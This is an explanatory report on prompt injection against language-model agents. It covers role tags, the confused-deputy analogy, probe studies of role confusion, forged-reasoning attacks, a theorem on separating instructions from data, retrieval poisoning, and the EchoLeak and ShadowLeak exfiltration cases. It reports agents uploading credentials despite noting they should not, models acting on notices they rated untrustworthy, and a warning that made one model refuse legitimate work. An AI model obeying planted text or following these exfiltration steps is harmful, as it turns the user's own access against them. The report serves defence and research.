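# How AI systems are compromised by hostile content they read, and which separations prevent it

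## What does it mean for an AI to be compromised by something it reads?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. The attacker writes something the model will read while working, such as an email, a web page or a code comment, and words it to make the model do what the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the computer that runs the model, only a way to put the text where the model will read it.

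*Untrusted content* is text, code or images that reach a model from someone with no right to instruct it, and most useful work involves some. An assistant that summarises email, for example, has to read messages from anyone who knows the address. Suppose a user asks it only to summarise the latest message, which comes from a stranger. The message proposes a meeting on Thursday at ten and ends with a request to send the user's tax records to an outside address. Whether the assistant sends the records depends on how the model handles that request.

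### How the email reaches the model

A language model takes its input as a sequence of tokens, each about the size of a word or part of a word. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) stress in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation, any retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning are all part of a single sequence.

The application marks off the parts with *role tags*, which indicate whether a stretch of text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Each tag also gives its text a rank. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, OpenAI's own rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it.

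An *agent* is a language model that can call tools, such as sending mail or running code. The model itself still produces only text, and the surrounding application turns some of that text into actions. With the email assistant it goes like this:

1. The developer's message tells the model that it is an email assistant and lists the available tools, among them one that reads mail and one that sends it.
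2. The user's message asks for a summary of the latest email.
3. The model writes a short piece of text addressed to the reading tool. The application recognises the address, runs the tool and adds the email to the sequence under a tool tag.
4. The application runs the model again on the whole sequence, which now includes the paragraph about tax records. The model writes either an answer for the user or another tool call.

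If the model writes a call to the sending tool, the application sends the mail from the user's account. The call has the same form whether the user's request or the stranger's paragraph prompted it, so the application cannot distinguish the two cases from the call alone.

The stranger who sent the email cannot change the tool tag around it, because the application sets the tag. But the model reads the tag as input, just as it reads the email. It learned during training to give the tag weight, and nothing outside the model enforces this. Ye and colleagues found that models often go by how a passage sounds and disregard its tag.

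### Obeyed, treated as content, or dropped

In the worst case, the model follows the paragraph's instructions. It uses the sending tool to send out the tax records, and may then write an ordinary summary of the meeting proposal. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) sketches an early version of this case, in which an assistant opens a message about a ten o'clock meeting and then forwards the entire inbox to the sender.

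The model can also treat the paragraph as part of the email's content. The summary then includes the meeting proposal and mentions the request to send tax records to an outside address. OpenAI gives a similar example of the desired behaviour. A user pastes in an article on productivity and wants help drafting an email about it. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward any matches. The model should draft the email, point out the odd request, and ask whether the user meant it.

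Or the AI could leave out the paragraph and summarize only the meeting. That keeps the tax records safe, but the user never learns that a stranger tried to get them. It would also fail if the sender were really the user's accountant, because the request for tax records would be the main point of the message and a summary without it would be useless.

Wallace and colleagues trained a model to reach both safe outcomes, depending on the task. For web browsing, they taught it to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. For narrow text tasks, they taught it to treat planted text as data. In one training example, the task is to pick out the main verbs, the input is a fake command, and the correct answer lists the command's verbs.

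An AI *considers* a text when it uses the text as material for its task, for example by translating, summarising or judging it. It *adopts* a text when it lets the text determine its goals, actions or beliefs without independent grounds. The assistant that sent the tax records adopted the paragraph. The one that reported the request considered it, and the one that left the paragraph out did neither.

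An AI can adopt what it reads even when the text contains no command. If a stranger's email states that a supplier has changed its bank account, the AI's summary can attribute the claim to the sender or repeat it as fact. Repeating it as fact may cost the user money, even if the AI never runs a tool. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a model must decide whether a comment on a website is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and assures any language model reading it that it is relevant and not spam, but the model should still classify it as spam.

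The phrase "without independent grounds" matters because people often want a model to act on what it reads. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the instructions in the project's documentation. OpenAI treats this as authority delegated by the user, and asks the model to judge how far the delegation goes. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm. In one example, a user tells the model to follow new security procedures on an internal company page. An attacker has altered the page to include directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model should stop and check before following these directions, even though the user told it to follow the page.

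Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the intended character and conduct of the company's Claude models, distinguishes instructions by their source. Instructions carry weight when they come from "principals", meaning Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Instructions inside documents, search results and tool results count as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them. Both this document and OpenAI's describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully match what its document describes.

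### Who the attacker is

The attacker in the email example controls only the wording of one message. He does not see the developer's instructions, does not know what the user will ask, and cannot type into the conversation. The victim is the user, who did nothing wrong.

People first met the problem in a different form. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the task and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and argued that this was a security hole, since developers were already building products by adding users' text to their own instructions. Within days,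 strangers got a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, to repeat its hidden instructions and threaten the president.

In those cases the person who typed the hostile text was also the one using the model, which makes the injection *direct*. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the *indirect* form, in which the hostile text arrives through a document, web page or tool, so the attacker and the user can be different people. An attacker could leave text on a public page for a search to retrieve, send it by email, hide it in an image, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. They tested indirect injection on their own applications and on real products, including the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page a user had open. Instructions on that page affected the assistant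 even when they were invisible to the user.

People often use *prompt injection* and *jailbreak* loosely, but they differ. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to break its own safety rules, for example to help write a phishing email. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes the two by what goes wrong. A jailbreak makes the model violate a safety policy, while a prompt injection makes it treat the attacker's content as instructions. One attack can do both. But emailing a file is a normal part of the assistant's job. It violates no safety policy and would be correct if the user had asked for it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to protect the tax records, because the model has to correctly identify whose request it is.

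Data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection, during training. The attacker tampers with the material from which the model learns, and the resulting fault stays in the model across every conversation. An injection doesn't change the model and works only while the planted text is in the sequence, unless the agent copies that text into a memory that it reads again later, a possibility Greshake and colleagues raised. Natanzi and Tang observe that the word "poisoning" can mislead, because researchers also use it for planting documents in a collection that a model searches. In this report, such a document is untrusted content, and if it makes the model act for the attacker, the attack is indirect prompt injection.

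### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy (1988) described a version of this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, long before language models. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Customers could name a file in which the compiler would put debugging notes. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging notes, and the compiler wrote over it, destroying the billing information.

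The customer had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's having authority from both the customer and the company. It could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. A program is a *confused deputy* when someone with less authority gets it to misuse its own. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file instead of a name. He could not give it one for the billing file, because he would not have one.

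The email assistant is in much the same position. It holds the user's authority over the mailbox, and the stranger, who has none, writes a paragraph that gets the assistant to use that authority on the stranger's behalf. If anything, the assistant is more vulnerable than the compiler, because the Tymshare customer could fill in only a file name, while the stranger can propose a whole new action.

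### Why SQL injection is a misleading comparison

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on websites that use databases. SQL is a language programs use to give commands to a database. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a username. An attacker can then type a "username" that ends the intended command and begins a new one, which could delete a table of records. A *parameterised query* reliably prevents this. The program sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it and supplies the username separately, so the database treats the username as a value whatever characters it contains.

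Willison at first hoped for something similar, a model with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate slots, and it was still vulnerable to the attack. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought the two-slot solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models are built.

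The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C (2025), argues that the comparison gives developers false hope. A database already handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can enforce that difference. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions, marking which text is data, and scanning for attacks all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

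The task itself adds to the difficulty, because a model cannot summarise an email without working out what it says, including the paragraph about tax records. A database, by contrast, can store a username without interpreting it.

David C prefers the older idea and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He thinks nobody can fully fix a model the way Hardy could fix the compiler, so developers should limit what a confused model can do, using ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. He argues from how the models work and offers no proof, saying there is "a good chance" that no equivalent of the parameterised query will ever arrive. He worries that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. Websites adopted databases long before most of them protected against the attack, and about a decade of break-ins followed.

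### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on how often these attacks succeed comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. The first version pairs 97 ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. After each run, fixed code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The benchmark uses code for this because the planted text might also fool a language model acting as judge.

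The benchmark has since grown to over 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers. The benchmark's main measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. This rate does not reflect whether an assistant tells the user about the request for tax records.

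## Why does a language model take text it reads for an order or for its own thought?

If the model sends the tax records even though the stranger's email is correctly tagged, it either didn't recognize that the request came from the email or recognized this and complied anyway. Ye and colleagues argue for the first explanation, which they call *role confusion*. On their account, when text sounds like the user or like the model's own reasoning, the model gives it the authority of that role.

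A model that reliably represents an email as tool output can ignore a command in it, whatever the wording. Otherwise, the model may still resist if it recognises the attack from its training, such as a request to upload a file of passwords, but an attacker can keep rewording the request until the model no longer recognises it. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mostly on such recognition. To test this, they needed to measure which role a model assigns to a passage before it responds.

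### Role probes

For every token in a sequence, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called the token's *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the token from those numbers. If a simple probe predicts the property well, the hidden state contains information about it.

Ye and colleagues trained their probes for roles on neutral web text instead of ordinary conversations. In a conversation, a user's message sits inside user tags and also reads like a question or request, so a probe could learn the phrasing and ignore the tag. For each model, they took 250 passages of about a thousand tokens and made five copies of each, one in each kind of tag: system (the developer's instructions), user, reasoning, assistant (the model's answers) and tool. Because the words were identical in all five copies, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on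 the hidden states. They also added filler text so that a passage's position would not indicate its role.

The probe assigns each token a probability for each role. The *reasoning score* is the probability of the reasoning role, which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness", after "chain of thought". The *user score* is the probability of the user role, which they call "Userness". The researchers kept a probe only if it also identified roles correctly in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

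### One conversation under three sets of tags

Ye and colleagues' main example is a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. They fed it the same conversation three times and changed only the tags.

With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. With no tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if the user had typed all of it, the reasoning scored 85% again, and its user score was only 2%.

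The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded just as strongly to untagged text written like the model's reasoning. In the part of the hidden state that the probe measures, this style has the same effect as a reasoning tag. When the style and the tag conflicted, the style had the stronger effect.

That result came from one conversation in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues note that this model separates its roles unusually well, and that the reasoning role is often harder to pick out in other models. They therefore tested the user role more broadly, with 200 conversations and four open models. They put users' messages inside tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would also appear. If the tags alone determined the user score, it should have dropped to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88%, and the tool score never reached 20%. The tags did have some effect. In gpt-oss-20b,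 the user score fell from 99.7% to 87.6%.

The system role depends on a different cue, the text's position in the sequence. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start scored close to 100% for the system role even without a tag, and the score fell as the text went on. A correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens in scored only about 5%.

Ye, commenting online as charlescye, suspects that models learn to identify the source of text by its style during pretraining on ordinary text, before developers train them to use roles. Later training may not remove this habit, because style and tag agree in nearly every normal conversation, so a model that relies on style will rarely make a mistake until someone sets out to exploit it.

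### Forged reasoning

A reasoning model normally acts on its earlier conclusions without working them out again. If style alone can make the model treat a passage as its own reasoning, an attacker should be able to plant a conclusion. Ye and colleagues had a second model write short passages in the target's reasoning style, each concluding that a forbidden request was permitted.

They tried this on agents that could run commands on a computer. Each had to summarise a Wikipedia page while working in a folder that held a file of secret credentials. One version of the page hid a command to upload the file. Another hid the same command followed by forged reasoning that justified it. The researchers tested 100 pages in each version and counted any attempt to upload the file as a success. The command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time in most models and 26% of the time in gpt-oss-20b. With forged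 reasoning, the rate was between 56% and 70% in every model. In one run, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent noted that it should not upload secrets, but it then uploaded them.

Forged reasoning also worked as a jailbreak when a user typed it directly. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time under ordinary attacks. With forged reasoning added, the three GPT-5 models complied between 17% and 52% of the time, and the other three complied more than 80% of the time.

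The models might have found the forged argument persuasive without mistaking it for their own thoughts, so Ye and colleagues replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%, which is hard to explain if the models were judging the argument on its merits.

Next they rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping its argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, smoothing out only the clipped grammar typical of its reasoning lowered the rate to 26%, and replacing only a two-word phrase lowered it to 42%. The reasoning scores also fell. In that model, the original forgeries averaged 79%, higher than the model's real reasoning at 68%, and the rewritten versions averaged 29%.

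The targets were leading models of late 2025. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning. They believe these models have learned to rely less on text that looks like reasoning, including their own. That would make it harder to predict a model's actions by reading its reasoning, which works only if the model acts on what it has written. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Outsiders cannot probe the hidden states of closed models, and charlescye describes the link between resisting injections and relying less on one's own reasoning as anecdotal.

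Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. An agent that does this could approve its own actions.

### Correlation and cause

Forged reasoning is an unusual attack, so Ye and colleagues also tested a more common one, a command in a web page. They kept the wording of the command fixed, again to upload the credentials file, and wrote 212 frames of text to surround it. Some frames stated that the command came from the user, some attributed it to a tool, and others copied the tag formats of other models or gave no indication of the source. Only 24% of the frames attributed the command to the user, but every frame in the top 5% by user score did. Merely claiming that a particular source was speaking changed how the model represented the same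 words.

The researchers then ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b. The agent tried to send the file in 2% of the attempts with the lowest user scores and 70% of those with the highest. The jailbreaks showed a similar rise, from 9% to 90%, across 626 styled and rewritten forgeries. Since the scores come from the input alone, they predict the outcome before the model writes anything.

The researchers changed the style of the forgeries while keeping the argument, so something about the rewriting caused the fall from 61% to 10%. The rise from 2% to 70% is only a correlation between the user score and success, so it does not show that the model acts on whatever the probe measures.

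Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses, tried to close this gap. He repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. He then changed the model's hidden states without changing the text, pushing them towards or away from the probe's reasoning direction. The attack success rate barely changed. It also barely changed when he pushed the hidden states along a direction built to separate obedience from refusal, so his method may have been too weak to reveal any effect.

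Mogford next replaced the hidden states of a styled forgery with those of its rewritten version, and the success rate fell from 75% to 25%. A random change of the same size lowered it as much, so he couldn't attribute the drop to the role. He leaned towards the view that the reasoning score only accompanies the real cause, because about 95% of the difference between styled and rewritten forgeries lay outside the directions his probe measured, and because the score no longer predicted success among forgeries of the same style. He tested only 16 harmful questions and did not reach a conclusion.

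Replying as charlescye, Ye agreed that the probe's direction measures the model's sense of role but probably doesn't control it, and that rewriting a forgery changes many things at once. He bases the causal claim on the 1,000 attempts, which all used the same command. Obedience comes after the measurement, so it can't have caused the user score. Any third factor would have to vary with the real tags, respond to false claims about the speaker, and influence obedience. In his view, anything that does all three is the role itself or part of it.

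The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the frame affecting the agent only by changing the perceived role. A frame might also make the command more prominent, or make it look like an attack the model learned to refuse. The user score strongly predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each frame declared, which supports Ye. But the declared role also had a smaller effect of its own, so the probe missed something about the frame that mattered, possibly one of these other effects. The experiments establish that an attacker can raise the success rate by imitating or claiming a trusted role. Role confusion is a likely reason, but the experiments don't show that it is the only one.

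### Knowing the role and obeying anyway

The other possibility was that a model registers where a command came from but obeys it anyway. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Readable Before Actionable* that this can happen. They wrote prompts in which the same command, such as a simple sum, was either something the user wanted done or part of a note the user wanted summarised. Half the prompts put the command in quotation marks. They trained probes on one pairing of role and format and tested them on the reverse, so that a probe relying on the quotation marks would fail.

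The probes still ranked an instruction above a piece of data in about 92% of pairs in two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation did no better than guessing. These models evidently encode some information about whether a command is an instruction to follow or part of the data.

This is consistent with the tomato experiment. In Yu and colleagues' prompts, the user says explicitly how to treat the command, and nobody imitates another speaker. A model can follow such a cue and still be fooled by a web page that sounds like the user. The two kinds of prompt also ask for different tasks, so the probes may partly have detected whether the model was about to calculate or to summarise.

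The same internal signal can control a model's behaviour in one setting and only predict it in another. Yu and colleagues took the direction in the hidden states that separates instructions from data and used it to score 192 runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office software. Half of the runs had been hijacked, and when a hijacked run was paired with one that had not been, the hijacked run scored higher in up to about 83% of pairs. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that role scores predict attack success. But when Yu and colleagues edited the hidden states along this direction in AgentDojo's simulated Slack, attack success stayed close to its original 34.6%. Editing along a different direction, found by comparing hijacked runs with resisted ones, reduced it to 21.2%. In a simpler artificial test, editing along the instruction-and-data direction did reduce attack success,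 from 46% to 26%.

The effect of the intervention also depended on the layer. In Qwen, the researchers swapped the role component between a prompt that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator. Swaps at layers up to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, although the role was already readable by then. Swaps at layers 18 to 22 changed the choice in 82–98% of cases. These prompts contained no attack, so the test shows only where the model is sensitive to the role component.

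*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a related effect when the developer's and user's instructions conflict. Shifting a model's hidden states along a single direction made it favour the developer's instructions, and shifting them the opposite way made it favour the user's. In one example, a strong shift made the answer incoherent.

Role confusion is therefore probably an incomplete explanation. A model may mistake the source of a command, or it may represent the source correctly but fail to use that information. A defence that only made roles easier to read inside the model would address the first failure but could leave the second. Yu and colleagues' edits are not a ready defence either. In Llama, an edit using a fixed direction did not help against attacks adapted to it, and the attack success rate went from 26.3% to 27.4%.

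### The inseparability theorem

Willison (2026) took the role-confusion work to confirm that models cannot tell their own privileged text from untrusted input. The experiments show that particular models distinguish the two poorly, but not whether a better-trained model could do it well. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no amount of training can guarantee that a model will tell them apart.

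Their theorem concerns a property they call *semantic-faithful control*. They divide the model's input into a trusted part *s*, written by the developer, and an untrusted part *u*. Control decisions are those with consequences beyond the wording of an answer: whether to refuse, call a tool, write to memory or pass the request to another system. Let C(s, u) be the probabilities of the possible control decisions. The property requires that

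if *u* and *u′* have the same meaning, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′).

The meaning of an email may affect whether the assistant calls a tool, but the way the email is encoded must not. The assistant must be equally likely to call the tool whether a request is written in plain English or in a simple code.

The proof has three parts, and the first concerns origins. Suppose an observer sees one hidden state and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

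P = ½(1 − TV).

TV stands for *total variation distance*, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each possible state. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no state in common.

Suppose there are only two states, A and B. Trusted text produces A 95% of the time and B 5%, and untrusted text does the opposite. The probabilities for trusted and untrusted text differ by 0.9 in each state, so TV = ½(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9. The observer does best by guessing "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for B. This is wrong 5% of the time, which matches the formula, ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.05. The error reaches zero only if the two kinds of text never produce the same state.

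Second, untrusted text always reaches the computation behind control decisions. A model combines information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and it could not summarise the email without attending to it. Third, training covers only a finite number of the unlimited forms any meaning can take, so correct behaviour on the trained forms does not establish correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing operating only within this shared processing can guarantee the property.

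### What the theorem leaves open

The first part depends on overlap between the hidden states of trusted and untrusted text. The model's raw input certainly overlaps, because a word enters as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap persists in later layers, where the model has taken the surrounding tags into account. They object that attackers can forge tags, but Ye and colleagues point out that providers usually stop outsiders from entering the real ones. If nobody can forge the tags, an ordinary program could use them to label the source of every token without error. A model could in principle carry such labels through all its layers, but whether it does depends on its training.

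Pant and colleagues support the assumption with measurements from Llama 3.1 8B. The distance between hidden states from system prompts and from users' messages rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 near the output. They read this as overlap that never disappears. Unlike total variation, though, their measure can be below its maximum even when two groups don't overlap at all. The role probes are better evidence, since user-style text in tool tags still looked mostly like user text, but a probe measures only part of the hidden state. Overlap in current models is likely, but nobody has measured the total variation that the formula needs.

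The formula also would not give an attack success rate. If the error in guessing the origin of random passages is 5%, the share of injections that succeed could be lower, because the model might refuse an attack whose pattern it recognises, or higher, because an attacker can choose text from the region where the two kinds overlap.

Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. An assistant would have this property if it forwarded the tax records whenever an email asked, in any language or code, and would lack it if it almost never forwarded them but was very slightly more likely to do so for one phrasing than another. Pant and colleagues' conclusion that perfect prevention is impossible therefore doesn't follow directly from the theorem. Their point about finite training does carry over, because passing any number of tests cannot prove that a model will resist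 every possible injection.

"Cannot be guaranteed" is also a much weaker claim than "will fail", because a model could resist every attack anyone ever tried and still come without a guarantee. In Pant and colleagues' own test, two models refused all five kinds of injection. The planted text changed the length and tone of some answers, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not violate their property. For actual failures, they cite earlier work in which adding strings of seemingly meaningless characters to a harmful request made several models comply. They accept that imperfect defences are still worth having.

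The theorem also does not cover systems that enforce the separation by design. Pant and colleagues list models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate components, models designed to stop untrusted text from influencing certain computations, and systems in which software outside the model decides which tools may run. If the email application itself refused to send tax records to an unknown address, the theorem would not apply to that decision, even if the model misidentified who had asked.

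## What can a hostile document, web page or email do to an AI that reads it?

A model can wrongly treat an outsider's text as an order only if the text enters its input. In the tax-records example, the user asked about the latest email, so the stranger only had to send one. But often the application selects what the model reads by searching a mailbox, a company's files or the web, and the attacker's text must appear in the results to affect the model.

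### How a search selects what the model reads

Many applications use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means that they look up passages relevant to a question and add them to the model's input. A typical system, as Zou, Geng and colleagues describe it in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns every passage in the collection into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
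2. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns the question into an embedding too.
3. The application calculates how similar the question's embedding is to that of each passage, and keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores.
4. It adds those *k* passages to the model's input along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer.

A planted passage therefore has to meet two conditions. It must score among the top *k* for the question the attacker cares about, which Zou and colleagues call the *retrieval condition*. Once in the input, it must lead the model to the output the attacker wants, which they call the *generation condition*. The chance of success is

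P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(output changes, given retrieval).

The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would rank very high but give the model no reason to change its answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each passage in two parts, one to make it rank high and one to change the model's answer.

An attacker can meet the second condition with an instruction that the model follows or a false claim that it treats as true, and these need different defences.

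### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. The attack went like this:

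1. The attacker emailed an employee. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections failed to stop the message, and the employee did not have to open it.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot's search returned the attacker's email along with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions in the email. It picked out the most sensitive information in its input and wrote it into the web address of an image, which it included in its answer.
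4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, as browsers do automatically. The request carried the information to the attacker's server.

The employee's only part in this was to ask the question in step 2. The researchers' first version used a link, which the employee had to click. An image removed the need for a click, but Copilot's web page loaded images only from approved addresses. One way around this restriction, through Microsoft's SharePoint service, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The final version went through a Microsoft Teams service and required neither a click nor an accepted invitation, which is why the researchers called the attack "zero-click".

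The attack worked only if Copilot retrieved the email, and the attacker could not know what the employee would ask. The researchers therefore wrote a long email covering many common office topics, such as taking leave, so that it would match many different questions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for various topics but gives no success rate. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not show the employee where the image came from.

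Copilot was a confused deputy here, using its own access to the company's data on the outsider's behalf. Everything in its input was at risk, including the earlier conversation and any files it had fetched.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The flaw became public on 11 June, and Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

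The same paper describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches many sources and writes a report. The agent had access to a user's Gmail account and the web. An email with hidden instructions made it find sensitive messages, put data from them into a web address, and visit that address. The researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the service's computers, not the user's, so an employer monitoring its own network might not see it.

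Researchers staged both attacks. The attacks showed that someone could steal data from widely used products by planting an instruction, but they don't establish how often a real attacker who didn't know the employee's habits would have succeeded.

### Falsehoods that contain no order

For their own attack, Zou and colleagues chose questions and a false answer to each, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and planted passages supporting the false answers. The passages did not need to contain instructions to the AI. In one test, they added five passages per question to a collection of about 2.7 million, and the system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. The attackers could not see the collection, the retrieval software or the model.

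Those models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and the system searched only once before answering. A newer agent can search repeatedly and compare sources, so it could discover that a passage is false. Several later experiments have tested whether agents detect false passages.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four small imitation internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that a model could not answer from memory. They also removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four tries. For the remaining 587 questions, they compared normal search results with results that had one false article at the top of the first search. The false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. True articles contradicting it were available, and the agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls, but they rarely searched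 further when sources disagreed and remained confident in their wrong answers.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, ran a similar test with newer models and realistic research tasks. For each of 100 tasks, they chose a conclusion, checked by hand that it was false, and had a model write documents supporting it. They placed these documents where the agents would search. They counted a report as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned the conclusion.

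Without a planted document, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted it, across two open-source research agents that each ran on three models. Planting more documents made little difference, and the average peaked at 61% with three. The document's style mattered more, as 61% of reports adopted the conclusion when the document looked like a research paper, compared with 37.5% when it looked like a social media post.

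The agents could spot these falsehoods when asked to check for them. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with search tools check each document, and kept only the documents that all five judged misleading. The agents ran on three of those five models, yet they often adopted the falsehoods when they met them during other work.

The effect of timing supports this explanation. When the document arrived before or during the research, about 40–44% of reports adopted its conclusion. When it arrived just before the agent wrote its final report, 85.5% did, probably because the agent had no steps left to find contrary evidence.

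Position in the search results hardly mattered in Zhu and colleagues' test. This is compatible with Shah and Ozgur's result, because they compared a false article at the top with no false article. Neither experiment measured how hard it is to get a false document into real search results. Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted false conclusions, in 27% of reports when given one false document and 54% when given three, but the researchers had to supply those documents directly.

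Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents answering different questions on a topic keep returning to the same few pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could make agents retrieve the text in 57–76% of runs on a topic and cite it in 38–51% of reports. A citation is weaker than an endorsement, but even a mention helps an attacker who, as here, wants a product or company recommended.

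### Distrusting a notice and acting on it

A false belief does more damage when the model can act on it, as in the earlier example of a supplier's changed bank account. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave five models 196 false notices, each with a genuine counterpart. The notices requested an action, such as making a payment or changing a calendar entry. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and then a user asked it to act on the notice using simulated tools.

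A low rating often didn't stop a model from taking the harmful action. When models had rated a notice 3 or lower, they still took the harmful action between 27% of the time (Gemini-3.6-Flash) and 99% of the time (Qwen3-14B). Asking for a rating still made the models more careful. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and from 29% to 48% for Gemini.

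The user's request makes the results harder to interpret, because a model might doubt a notice and still think the decision belongs to the user. But the user could not know about the doubt unless the model raised it, and a careful assistant would do so before sending money. Four of the five models were also fairly small open ones, so the higher figures may not apply to leading systems.

A short warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it also made some of them refuse legitimate work. Much of Gemini's added safety came from doing less. With the warning, its harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine notices it handled correctly also fell, from 89% to 48%.

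### Why a filter for instructions misses false claims

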